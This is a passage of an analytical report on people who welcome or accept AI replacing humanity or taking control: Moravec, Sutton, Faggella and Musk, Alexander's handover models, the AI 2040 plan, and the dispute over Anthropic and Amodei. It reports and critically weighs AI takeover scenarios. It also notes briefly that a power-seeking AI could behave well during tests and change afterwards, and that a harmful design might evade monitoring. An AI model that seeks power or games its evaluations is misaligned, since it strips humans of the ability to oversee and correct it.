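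The usual safeguard is a manipulation check, a question about whether participants took in what the researchers varied. The Corion experiments seem to pass easily. In the second one, participants rated Corion's sentience at 69 out of 100 after reading that it had feelings and at 6 after reading that it had none. Yet Emma was rated no higher than an ant in most versions, although the case for her sentience was much stronger. The questions probably explain part of the difference. Corion's readers had just seen a list of facts about an invented assistant and may have repeated them. Emma's readers had to say whether her feelings were *real*, and to rate her alongside an ant and a human. A check with such comparisons is harder to pass by remembering the text.

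Researchers can also test their wording in advance. Before the Corion experiments, Pauketat and colleagues ran three pilot studies with 374 people to find out what laypeople mean by autonomy and sentience and try out the descriptions. The 37-point rise in Corion's perceived autonomy showed that checking for beliefs about things the text did not mention is just as important. In a replacement study, that would mean asking every respondent how conscious, kind and powerful they imagined the successors to be, and whether they thought humans had suffered.

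People may avoid harming an AI even if they doubt that it can suffer. Allen, Caviola and Joshua Lewis had Americans play a game with a version of ChatGPT that claimed to suffer. In each of three rounds, players could earn an extra five cents by "harming" it, and it would then plead with them to stop. An early version of the study found that players rated its capacity to suffer at 9.5 out of 100 before the game and 15.1 afterwards. Yet Caviola told PRISM that players chose harm only about half the time. Many explained that harming it was wrong anyway, or that they didn't want to be the kind of person who would do it. Some people might judge replacement similarly, by what agreeing to it would reveal about humanity, and for them it may hardly matter whether the successors are conscious.

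Researchers can deal with disbelief by asking all respondents, before they read the scenario, whether they think an AI could ever be conscious. They can then measure the effect of consciousness separately among those who say yes, those who say no and those who are unsure, with random assignment intact within each group. This is better than dropping everyone who fails the check, which would undo the random assignment. People who believe in conscious AIs are probably more comfortable with AI already, whereas almost anyone can believe in AIs that feel nothing, so the remaining groups would contain different kinds of people.

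## Which AI researchers and technology leaders have welcomed replacement?

Several well-known AI researchers and technology figures have said that AI replacing humanity would be good, or at least acceptable. The roboticist Hans Moravec, the computer scientist Richard Sutton and the AI market researcher Daniel Faggella have said so most clearly. People often add Google co-founder Larry Page, but the evidence about him is other people's memory of an argument at a party. Elon Musk's position is less clear. In 2014 he hoped that humanity was not just a means of starting up digital superintelligence, but in 2026 he described that role as one in which humanity could succeed.

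### Moravec's mind children

*In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (Wright, 2026) quotes a 1987 passage in which Moravec predicted that machines would grow into "something transcending everything we know". He thought that when the machines called themselves our descendants, people could take pride in them. He published his book *Mind Children* a year later.

In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 *Wired* profile, Charles Platt described how Moravec expected this to happen. By about 2040, robots would do every job better than people. Governments would tax the automated companies and pay everyone a lifelong pension, so that retirement could begin at birth. Some companies would move their factories and research into space, where a bankruptcy could leave the robots running with nobody in charge. Those robots would compete and redesign themselves until they far surpassed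 the machines on Earth and wanted the planet for their own purposes. Moravec didn't think humanity would last long after that, but he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

When Platt called this humanity's demise, Moravec objected. "The robots will be a continuation of us," he said, and they would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. But parents normally live out their lives while their children grow up, whereas in Moravec's scenario everyone on Earth could die at once. Moravec answered that the machines might later bring people back by recreating the whole of human civilisation in a simulation.

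Moravec set few conditions on the successors. He thought a robot could act conscious and claim to be, and nobody could then prove it wasn't. He expected the machines to keep many human priorities, because humans would write their first programs. But the machines that take over in his scenario are the ones that evolved without human supervision, so they seem the least likely to have kept those priorities.

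Moravec's remarks about consent conflict. He told Platt that the free market would give people a choice, because they could decide whether to buy a cleaning robot, then whether to upgrade to one that learns, and later to one that claims to be conscious. But people who make those purchases have not agreed to the end of their species. He also said that progress "is inflicted on people", as evolution is, and that anyone who disliked it would get used to it. Moravec later wrote that people should give the machines every advantage and bow out once humans can no longer contribute, so he was recommending replacement as well as predicting it.

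Some of his contemporaries were appalled. Platt reports that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, considered *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*.

Hugo de Garis, another AI researcher, expected far more bloodshed than Moravec did. In his 2005 book *The Artilect War*, he predicted that humanity would split into "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines, and "Terrans", who want to stop them, and that a war between them would kill billions. Despite misgivings, he sided with the Cosmists and accepted that the machines might exterminate humanity. He was willing to risk replacement to create something greater, which is a weaker endorsement than Moravec's belief that replacement would itself be a happy ending.

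### Page and the charge of speciesism

In a well-known quarrel on this subject, Page accused Musk of "speciesism", an unfair preference for one's own species. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) dates the accusation to 2015 and says Page wanted to let digital minds take over.

Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* gives an important account of Page's side, which David Price quoted in a 2025 essay for The Wall Street Journal. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* draws on that essay and places the argument at Musk's birthday party in 2015. Page argued that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in "cosmic evolution". The longer extracts in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* add that Page thought restraining digital minds would be wrong and that people should let the best minds win. Slashdot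 dates the conversation to 2017, but that is the year *Life 3.0* came out.

The word "desirable" suggests that Page considered this future good and not merely unavoidable. But the wording comes from Tegmark's recollection, and Musk, who has also told the story, was arguing against Page. Page's reported position is mainly about leaving digital minds free, which could in principle lead to coexistence. Letting "the best minds win" implies that he would accept humans losing, but leaves open what would happen to them afterwards. Neither account includes any requirement that the winners be conscious or kind.

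### Sutton on succession

Sutton, who works at the University of Alberta, received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, in 2025. Unlike Page, he has explained his view at length in public. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a four-step argument that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people don't agree on how the world should be run.
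2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

If the argument works, it shows that unaugmented humans will lose their dominance, but not that they will die out, since a species can lose power and still survive. Sutton's "succession" is therefore broader than replacement and could include a handover or a merger.

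He told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, but he encouraged people to think positively about it. He ranked the arrival of designed minds with the formation of stars, planets and life as one of the great stages of the universe. He said people can choose whether to see AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by. Sutton (2026) made a similar case in *The future of AI*, a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles. In the abstract, Sutton calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, to be embraced with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

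Price asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. According to the extracts on Slashdot, Sutton replied that there was nothing sacred about human DNA and that most species eventually go extinct. If humans were "holding the universe back" from being the best it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK." This is the most direct acceptance of extinction by a leading AI researcher in any of these accounts, but it depends on the universe being better off without people, and Sutton didn't say who would establish that. Landymore's headline describes industry figures as "secretly hoping" that AI will wipe out humankind, but Sutton was answering a journalist on the record and didn't say he hoped for it.

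Sutton is also wary of controlling AI for humans' benefit. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his argument that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical. When Patel suggested teaching AIs good values, as parents teach children, Sutton asked whether there were any values that everyone could agree on. He was open to teaching general principles, but he didn't make good values a condition of succession.

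He was firmer about consent. He told Patel that any change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people, and called this a very important point. That is hard to reconcile with his four steps, because people can't refuse succession if the most intelligent beings will end up with the power whatever anyone wants. Perhaps he meant that individuals should be free to live as they like in a world that AIs dominate.

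### Price's "cheerful apocalyptics"

After seeing a post by Sutton, Price noticed a group of people who asked what was so bad about AI taking over. He called them the "cheerful apocalyptics" and described theirs as a niche position with influential believers. He had previously thought of AI leaders as either optimists, who expect AI to serve human interests, or "doomers", who fear that it will kill everyone.

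Price thought they shared a distaste for the human body and a version of the belief that might makes right. The first charge fits Moravec, who complained to Platt that people live just long enough to start figuring things out before their brains deteriorate. The second fits Sutton's question, as summarised by Slashdot, of why AI shouldn't be more powerful than people if it becomes smarter. It fits his answer about extinction less well, because that answer was about what would be best for the universe, and the strongest side isn't necessarily the best.

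To find out whether others agreed with Sutton, Price spoke to Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality who works at Microsoft but doesn't speak for the company. Lanier said that AI researchers often discussed such ideas at dinners and parties. At AI conferences, he had heard that having children makes people too committed to the human species. He said believers think that a "mind virus" makes people favour humans over AI, and that humans should get out of the way. He thought few people believed this, but that those who did held very influential positions.

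Lanier has spent decades among AI researchers and heard them talk outside interviews, so his testimony is good evidence that some of them privately hold successionist views. It is much weaker evidence of which ones or how many, because he named nobody, he is a critic who finds the idea "crazy", and a topic can come up at every party without many of the guests agreeing with it.

### The Worthy Successor symposium

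Faggella has done the most to build something like a movement around the idea. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences about creating a "worthy successor", his term for an AI so capable and morally valuable that people should want it to take over. Samuel attended for Vox, on the condition that she name only the keynote speakers she quoted.

Faggella asked the audience to think of consciousness as a flame, perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and of humanity as the torch that now carries it. He thought that if AI could carry the flame further, and have blissful experiences that humans can't imagine, people should consider letting it. The audience applauded loudly. He made the same point more crudely to Price, saying that moral value would not belong forever to creatures with opposable thumbs.

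For Faggella, then, replacement would be good only if the successor had the right qualities, and consciousness seems to be essential. An unconscious machine that wiped out humanity would put the flame out. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, David Shapiro (2026) describes Faggella's view as a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro used to believe something similar and is now a critic, but he still finds the arguments compelling.

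Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, disagreed with the symposium's premise and told the audience that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella, the organiser, called him brave and said Carson was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him, though this was a guess about his guests' views.

Samuel heard other opinions when a couple of dozen of them went for drinks on a hotel balcony. A biologist wanted humans to merge with AI and then let the AI direct the evolution of both. He said not everyone would make it through the transformation. A researcher at a major AI company thought it would be fine if no humans survived. "On the cosmic level", he said, "I'm okay with it." He thought the human spirit would live on in AIs because they have learned from human writing.

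The researcher, who was at a leading company, explicitly accepted human extinction, although he was speaking anonymously and over cocktails. As far as Samuel reports, he did not require the successor to be conscious. He did require it to be trained on human text, but today's chatbots already meet that condition.

Samuel also reports that the attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape US policy on AI. She takes this as a sign that successionism is becoming influential. Attendance shows that people at these companies are interested in the idea, but not that they support it, since Carson and Samuel also attended and neither does.

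### Verdon and effective accelerationism

The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts online as Based Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. Writing in Vox, Samuel reports that Verdon calls it a "meta-religion" based on faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. Its practical advice, in Samuel's summary, is to develop advanced AI as fast as possible, "even at the expense of humanity".

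That last phrase is hers. Verdon himself says that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that it doesn't matter whether minds run on living cells or on something else. Someone could say this while hoping either that everyone gets uploaded or that AIs replace everyone, but it at least shows that Verdon doesn't regard the survival of biological humans as essential. The movement also seems more enthusiastic about intelligence than about consciousness.

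Samuel says that technology heavyweights have "come on board" with this vision, but her examples show a looser association with it. The investor Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints". Garry Tan, the head of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company. Sam Altman of OpenAI posted to Verdon, "you cannot outaccelerate me."

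None of them was saying that AI should replace humanity. Many people use the e/acc label to mean little more than support for fast technological progress, and Altman's post reads as a joke or a boast. In his 2023 manifesto, according to Wright, Andreessen imagines humanity as the master of the cosmos, which is almost the opposite of making way for a successor.

### What each of them asks of a successor

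The table compares the six people on features that might make replacement more or less acceptable. "None reported" means that the accounts above include no such condition, not that the person would reject one.

| Person | View of replacement | Must the successor be conscious? | Must it have good values? | Must humans consent? | Must humans survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Good, and hard to stop | Seeming conscious may be enough | Expects it to inherit some human priorities | Says the market offers a choice, but also that progress is imposed | No, because machines continue humanity |
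| De Garis | A risk worth taking | None reported | None reported | No, expects a war over it | No |
| Page, according to others | Good | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Sutton | Inevitable; extinction acceptable if humans hold the universe back | None reported | Doubts that universal values exist | Wants change to be voluntary | No |
| Verdon | Good if it advances intelligence | None reported | None reported | None reported | No attachment to biological life |
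| Faggella | Good if the successor is worthy | Yes | It must have great moral value | None reported | No |

The record is weakest on consent. Moravec and Sutton both raise it, but each also describes a process that would go ahead without it. Faggella most clearly cares whether successors are conscious, so he would presumably reject some that Verdon would welcome.

Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read in the AI industry, has been more specific about what might persuade him. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, he considers whether the AIs would be conscious, whether they would be distinct individuals rather than one giant mind, and whether they would have art, philosophy and curiosity. He says he would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were clearly separate individuals. This is far from welcoming replacement, but he sets out conditions, whereas few of the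 people in the table have said what would make a successor unacceptable.

### Musk and the biological bootloader

Musk has compared humanity to a bootloader for 12 years, and his tone has changed more than his prediction. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, an essay by Ginevra Davis from March 2026, quotes two of the earlier posts, and Torres reproduces the latest:

| Date | What Musk posted | Attitude |
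|---|---|---|
| 3 August 2014 | "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", followed by the comment that this was "unfortunately" becoming more probable | Fear |
| 2 April 2025 | "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence" | Expectation, with no hope or regret |
| 5 October 2026 | Spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" | Some form of approval |

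Musk initially opposed replacement. Davis writes that in 2012 Musk told Demis Hassabis of DeepMind that he planned to protect humanity with a colony on Mars. Hassabis replied that a hostile superintelligence could follow people there, which left Musk speechless. Musk co-founded OpenAI three years later and then started his own company, xAI. According to Teslo, Musk first became interested in AI as a way to fight Page's successionism.

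Davis reads the 2025 post as the work of a man who had given up, but also sees in it awe at a grand cosmic process. In her own essay, she argues that humans probably can't ensure that superintelligence goes well for them, and that any who remained in a world run by digital minds would be right to feel marginalised. Yet she thinks that being a bootloader is not necessarily bad, and compares it to what immigrants to America did for other people. She seems to treat the loss of human dominance as inevitable and to look for a purpose in it. Teslo quotes her line that "man evolved to mine the silicon" and calls the essay the best account of the impulse to welcome humanity's end.

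She also points out that a computer doesn't necessarily delete its bootloader after using it. The metaphor therefore leaves open whether humans die out, which makes Musk's latest post harder to interpret.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller took it as proof that Musk sees humanity as only a bootloader, and wrote that Musk had finally revealed his true views. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, one of Musk's main rivals, said Musk was claiming that people are building a "successor species". Teslo wrote more cautiously that Musk "seems" to have accepted the possibility of replacement. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) reported that Musk had recast his old warning but still pointed out AI's risks.

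Miller's reading adds a word that Musk left out. In 2014, Musk hoped that humanity was not *just* a bootloader. In his 2026 post, he described what would count as success for a bootloader, and he could believe that while also thinking that humanity is more than a bootloader. He may have been looking for consolation in a future that he has long expected. But he called that future a "great" success without mentioning people at all, which is striking from someone who once argued with Page on humanity's behalf.

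Two weeks later Musk gave a fuller account to his biographer, Walter Isaacson, on a podcast broadcast on 20 October. According to an edited Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he said that AI could still threaten humanity's existence. But no individual could stop the race to build it, he said, so he had decided to take part and try to steer it. He argued that humans could not feasibly stay in control once machines think far faster than people. He said superintelligence would treat humans much as humans treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance rather than ruling them.

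Humans are still around in that future, so it resembles a handover more than replacement, although they don't appear to have much say in it. As a safeguard, Musk proposes making AI seek the truth and be curious about the universe, so that it finds human civilisation worth studying. This suggests that he still wants people to survive, which counts against the most alarming readings of his post. It doesn't fully refute them, because humans might survive only as long as AI chose to keep them, like chimpanzees in a reserve.

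### People the word "successionism" leaves out

Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the label obscures a larger group. Many in Silicon Valley oppose building separate AIs that would displace humans, but want people to become digital beings by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres calls both groups "pro-extinctionist" because in both futures something else replaces our biological species. A journalist who writes only about successionists could therefore give the impression that everyone else in the industry wants *Homo sapiens* to continue.

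Torres divides the agenda into two steps: people create or become a new posthuman species, and then that species replaces humanity. Someone can accept the first step and reject the second, hoping that ordinary humans and posthumans will live side by side. Torres considers this implausible because posthumans would run everything and would not keep ordinary humans around for long, since ordinary humans would use up resources and serve no purpose to them.

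The three main examples in Torres's article support the first step much better than the second:

- Altman has said that humans must merge with machines to survive the arrival of superintelligence. Torres agrees that he doesn't appear to be an AI successionist.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that digital copies of human minds might someday help humanity "transcend its physical limitations", while warning that they carry risks. Torres acknowledges that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out.
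- Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is best known for warning that AI will kill everyone, once asked whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around. Torres takes this to mean that there may be ethical reasons to get rid of them.

Altman and Amodei want a radical transformation of humanity but are not successionists, so Torres is right that the label misses something. But neither has said that unmodified people should disappear. Torres predicts that they would, but even if that is correct, people can support something without wanting all of its consequences. Yudkowsky's question comes closer to saying that they should, though it is a fragment of a spoken remark in a critic's article.

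The investor Peter Thiel is a similar case. As Wright recounts, the columnist Ross Douthat asked him in 2025 whether the human race should survive. Thiel hesitated, said yes, and then talked about people being able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. He was describing humans being transformed rather than replaced by AI, though critics have emphasized his hesitation.

Torres's distinction is often blurred among people who welcome AI successors. Moravec told Platt that humans could both change themselves and build robot children, and described a surgeon moving a patient's mind into a machine slice by slice. Sutton speaks of AI or augmented humans in the same sentence. Page and Faggella fit the successionist label better, because the heirs they describe are digital minds in their own right. Musk has moved between the two ideas. He founded the brain-implant company Neuralink to help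 humans merge with AI, and Vox says he "probably falls — or at least fell" among the transhumanists, who want to use technology to transform the human species.

Samuel's article, which Torres cites as an example of the term's spread, mentions transhumanists at Faggella's symposium. The biologist on the balcony, who was enthusiastic about merging with AI and expected only a select group of people to make the transition, may be the best example of what worries Torres. For everyone else, the future he described could be hard to tell apart from replacement.

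## Who in the AI industry wants to hand control to AI while humans survive?

Few people in the AI industry have said publicly that they want AI to take final control of society. The best-known defence of the idea comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, who would accept it only once people had satisfied themselves that the AI was trustworthy. AI 2040, a plan published in July 2026, recommends a partial handover on a similar condition. In November 2026, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees also favour an eventual handover. The company's head, Dario Amodei, denied the same day that he favours one. Many others expect a handover but would not choose it.

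### Handover without extinction

In October 2026, Alexander published *Against Against Handover*, a reply to critics of handing control to AI. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Alexander separates two views that critics tend to treat as one. Successionists want AI to succeed humans as rulers of the Earth even if that overrides human interests. Handoverists want humans to keep putting their own interests first, but think aligned AIs (ones that reliably share people's goals) might serve those interests best if they were in control. Alexander finds handoverism plausible and says almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism.

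A handoverist judges AI rule by what it does for people, and should oppose it if it would leave them worse off. Richard Sutton uses a different standard when he says that extinction would be OK if humans were holding the universe back, since the outcome could then be good even if people lose. The difference matters most before a handover, because people who later found they had misjudged the AI might be unable to do anything about it.

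The word "handoverism" spread quickly in November, and it soon covered both wanting to hand control to AI and expecting it to happen. The investor Bill Gurley combined the two when he told his followers that many people in AI believe humanity "should—or inevitably will" hand over control. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls handover the "silent consensus" of AI safety circles, but "people don't always think it's good," he told Axios. "Some people do."

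Parekh tries to sort prominent figures by attitude. He lists Alexander as welcoming handover if the AI is aligned, Elon Musk as resigned to it, and the Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown as expecting a "handoff", a word Brown used in a 2025 interview. Parekh relied on Teslo's essay, a survey of what company founders have said and his own reading, so the list is one commentator's judgement. That Brown expects a handoff doesn't show whether he would welcome one.

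### Alexander's five models

Alexander describes five forms AI rule might take. Parekh places them on a slider that starts with human control today and runs through Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God.

The models' names suggest how they differ. Kemalism is the ideology of Kemal Atatürk, who founded modern Turkey. The Turkish army saw itself as the guardian of his republic and removed elected governments several times. A Kemalist AI would presumably let humans govern and step in only when they threatened the constitution. President Claude, named after Anthropic's AI, suggests an AI that holds high office, and Parliament of Angels suggests many benevolent AIs that share power. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud and otherwise leaves them alone.

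The Night Watchman comes next to God, although it would interfere so little. An AI that could stop anyone anywhere from using violence would need enormous power, even if it seldom used it. People who hear that an AI "rules" may be thinking of how much it could do or of how much it would choose to do, which are separate questions.

Parekh and Teslo both read Alexander as favouring the God model. In the passage Teslo quotes, Alexander imagines that people have built a godlike AI and determined "to our own satisfaction" that it is fully aligned. He would then rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity than give it narrower instructions, and suggests asking it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". He endorses this only for an AI that people have judged fully aligned, and doesn't claim that any existing system would qualify.

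### The handover in AI 2040

AI 2040 is a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose earlier scenario, AI 2027, depicted a rapid AI takeover. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the six people who wrote AI 2040, including former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, think humanity can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. The group's announcement, *AI 2040 Plan A* (2026), calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction".

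Alexander wrote some of the text, though he isn't a listed author, and explained the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Under the plan, the United States and China agree to track almost all the world's AI chips and to inspect each other's data centres. They let AI improve at a controlled pace, then pause in the mid-2030s, when systems are about as capable as the best human minds. Guards, human monitors and AIs from rival companies watch these systems while they work on how to make AI trustworthy. Once people are "very certain" that the AIs are fully aligned, they hand the AIs what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government. The authors guess this could happen around 2040.

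Humans still set policy, with the American president and China's leader making day-to-day decisions. But if someone attempts a coup and tries to launch nuclear weapons for no reason, the AI that controls the missiles refuses. Alexander's explanation is that once AIs are aligned, the main remaining dangers come from people who start wars or break the treaty.

This resembles the Kemalist model more than the God model. It would still hand AI substantial control, because an AI that controls the missiles could presumably overrule any government. Alexander says humans would continue to run policy because the AIs are fully aligned and let them. If they were not fully aligned, the division of powers might not protect anyone.

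*Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) distinguishes handing off trust from handing off decision-making, and says that one can happen without the other. The missile arrangement involves a great deal of trust but few decisions, because the AI might go for decades without having to refuse an order.

AIs would later take on more decisions. In the scenario's epilogue, superintelligent AIs consult human governments and help chart humanity's future in space. One author, replying to a comment on the announcement, wrote that by this stage people "should mostly be handing off to the AIs", but conceded that it may be very difficult to make AIs wise enough for this and wished the group had thought about the problem more carefully. At least one author therefore endorses a role for AI well beyond guarding the missiles. But the plan as a whole responds to a technology that its authors think is coming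 anyway, and it doesn't show that they would choose AI rule if humanity could safely do without superintelligence.

### Why refusing AI rule might cost lives

Supporters of handover often start with driverless cars. If the statistics show that a car drives more safely than people do, a person who insists on driving puts others at risk for the sake of staying in control. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, the Axios report, says that Amodei and others extend this reasoning to AI that is demonstrably better at curing disease or preventing disasters, so that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Amodei rejects the conclusion that AI should govern. Applied to government, the argument runs as follows:

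1. Human governments make mistakes, and some of those mistakes kill people.
2. An AI could be wiser than any human government and care more about people's welfare.
3. People could establish that a particular AI was like this *before* giving it power.
4. Fewer people would then die under its rule, so every year of refusal would cost lives.
5. Self-government is not valuable enough to justify those deaths.
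6. People should therefore hand over control to that AI.

Critics mainly attack the third step, about verification. Teslo asks how anyone could determine that a godlike AI is benevolent. The comparison with cars is weakest here because engineers can count crashes over millions of journeys and recall a faulty model, whereas humanity might get only one chance to hand over control. Unlike a car, an AI that wanted power would also have a reason to behave well during every test and then change afterwards.

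Because of this problem, the plan in *AI 2040* includes years of research and constant monitoring. Alexander hopes that researchers might eventually replace today's systems with a more mathematical kind of AI whose alignment they could prove. But *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes the most concerning failure as a harmful AI design getting through all the safeguards.

Even someone who accepts all six steps could favour a long wait. Suppose AI rule would save 10 million lives a year, but an AI that only seemed trustworthy would kill all 8 billion people. Another year of checking would mean 10 million deaths that AI rule could have prevented, but it would still be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of disaster by more than 1 in 800 (10 million ÷ 8 billion). Alexander makes a similar trade-off without the numbers. He thinks delay lowers the risk from AI while the risks of nuclear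 war, engineered pandemics and other disasters accumulate, so he favours a delay of decades rather than centuries.

The writer Jack Despain Zhou thinks no amount of checking would be enough. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026), he argues that perfect alignment is impossible because no complex mind is fully aligned even with itself. He says people and societies are coalitions of competing wills, so any permanent settlement would create permanent losers, who would be right to reject it.

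This is a good objection to the phrase "fully aligned", which Alexander uses in both essays. It is less effective against the six steps, which require only that the AI be better than imperfect human governments. Zhou's stronger point is that no good outcome is possible when anyone gains absolute power, whatever their intentions. Voters can remove a flawed government but might never be able to remove a flawed AI.

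Amodei's public position conflicts with the fifth step instead. He wrote that society should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for "efficiency or security". If he means this strictly, passing even a perfect test of goodness would not give an AI the right to rule.

### The Axios report and the replies

Mills reported on 25 November that a common view inside Anthropic is that humanity should surrender "some decision-making power" to superintelligent AI. People familiar with internal discussions told Axios that some employees agree humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it.

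The report is evidence that some people at Anthropic endorse at least part of a handover, since "should" expresses approval and not only an expectation. But it doesn't include a number, and a "consensus among some employees" could describe ten people or a thousand. The sources are anonymous, and the view they describe covers "many cases", not necessarily the overall direction of society.

The wording also shifts in the report's headline, from giving AI some decision-making power to surrendering human free will, which goes much further. Mowshowitz called the framing uncharitable at best, and pointed out that he already gives an AI some decision-making power whenever he lets it write code.

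An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei has often advocated human control of AI and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Later that day, Amodei himself said it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender free will (Amanda Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Axios stood by its report and noted that it had covered Anthropic's response at length.

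Besides his denial about "free will", Amodei said that giving AI the power to govern would be a bad idea and that the case against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026). He distinguished governing from particular tasks that AI could be left to complete, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish.

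Amodei also said that "we may want limits" on recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build ever better AIs. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he didn't say where the limits should be, and that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September. Writing code under supervision isn't the same as governing, but if AIs came to develop their successors with little human understanding, people could lose control of the technology without anyone choosing to hand it over. Amodei said he doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously.

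Leaders of rival companies had already spoken out against handing control to AI. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier that month, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for all their "agency and control and voice in the future" was "a terrible sales pitch". Castro reports that he also called a gradual handover "a terrible idea". Altman's first remark could be about what the public will accept, but in the second he rejects the idea itself.

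All three men run or help run companies that need public goodwill, and most Americans reject AI rule in polls. Anthropic had gone public only a week before Amodei's post. Mills reports that some AI leaders are privately frustrated by talk of handing decisions to AI because they fear it adds to the backlash against the technology. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of commercial and political posturing, saying they praise human control while selling much the same automation as everyone else, but the same suspicion could apply to him. The three leaders' statements show what they publicly oppose, but are weaker evidence of what they would do with a superintelligence that seemed trustworthy.

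### Do Amodei's earlier statements contradict him?

Williams doesn't believe the denial and thinks that they do, though he finds other Anthropic leaders much more explicit. He also says that handoverism is mainstream in the effective altruism movement, which has strong ties to Anthropic. That could make it more likely that people at the company hold the view, but it doesn't show that Amodei does.

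Mills collected several of Amodei's earlier remarks, which make it possible to compare them with the denial:

| Remark | What AI would control | Is it handover? |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*: in one possible economy, AIs distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans | People's incomes | Close to it, though he offered it as a possibility and said the AIs' judgement could derive from human values |
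| November 2024 interview: AIs "will be the leaders" and will order humans around | Research groups | No, and it was a prediction |
| February 2026, *The New York Times*: in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over" | Decisions in those cases | Partly, depending on how many cases count |
| February 2026, CBS: democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if adversaries deploy them first | Weapons in combat | Not by itself, since governments could still decide when to fight |

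Context changes the meaning of the 2024 interview most. Amodei was describing a laboratory in which an AI professor directs human students. The Straits Times quotes his prediction that AI systems "will be the leaders", which sounds like a forecast of AI government. In the longer quotation in Mills's report, he first says that AIs will be "the PIs", or principal investigators, the scientists who head research groups.

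Amodei's remark to *The New York Times* is the clearest endorsement, because he said "we really want" to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. This fits his later distinction if he meant tasks such as driving or diagnosis, but it would be harder to reconcile with the denial if he also meant decisions about war or pandemics, where saving lives can't be separated from governing. He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. The Straits Times points out that his November post didn't address the earlier remarks, so it remains unclear which decisions he meant.

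The essay supports Williams better. An AI that decided what everyone received would have great power over people, even if they still elected a parliament. Parekh adds that Amodei once named the Culture as the closest picture of a good future. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, benevolent AIs called Minds run a rich civilisation where humans live very well. Someone could admire the Culture for its abundance and freedom without wanting the Minds in charge, and Parekh classes Amodei as ambiguous.

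Critics also cite an old Anthropic slide that emerged in litigation and described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The phrase suggests both that AI would rule and that humans would keep it confined, as in Tegmark's Enslaved God scenario. Mowshowitz, who dates the slide to 2023, doubts that it went through full corporate approval and says the words weren't Amodei's. The slide was the closest thing he could find to a contradiction of Amodei's denial, which he considers consistent with Amodei's other public statements.

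Williams may be right about some of Amodei's colleagues. Brown's word "handoff" fits Williams's claim, though Brown could be predicting a handoff rather than calling for one. But Mowshowitz reports that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who joined Anthropic in 2024, has disavowed the "silent consensus". The evidence best supports the view that Amodei wants AI to make many important decisions, has imagined futures in which it makes even more, and says that it should not govern.

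### Who would have agreed to it?

Teslo's main objection applies even to a benevolent AI. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean under AI rule, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. Zhou makes the same objection in personal terms, writing "I do not consent" to a future he doesn't want for his soon-to-be-born daughter.

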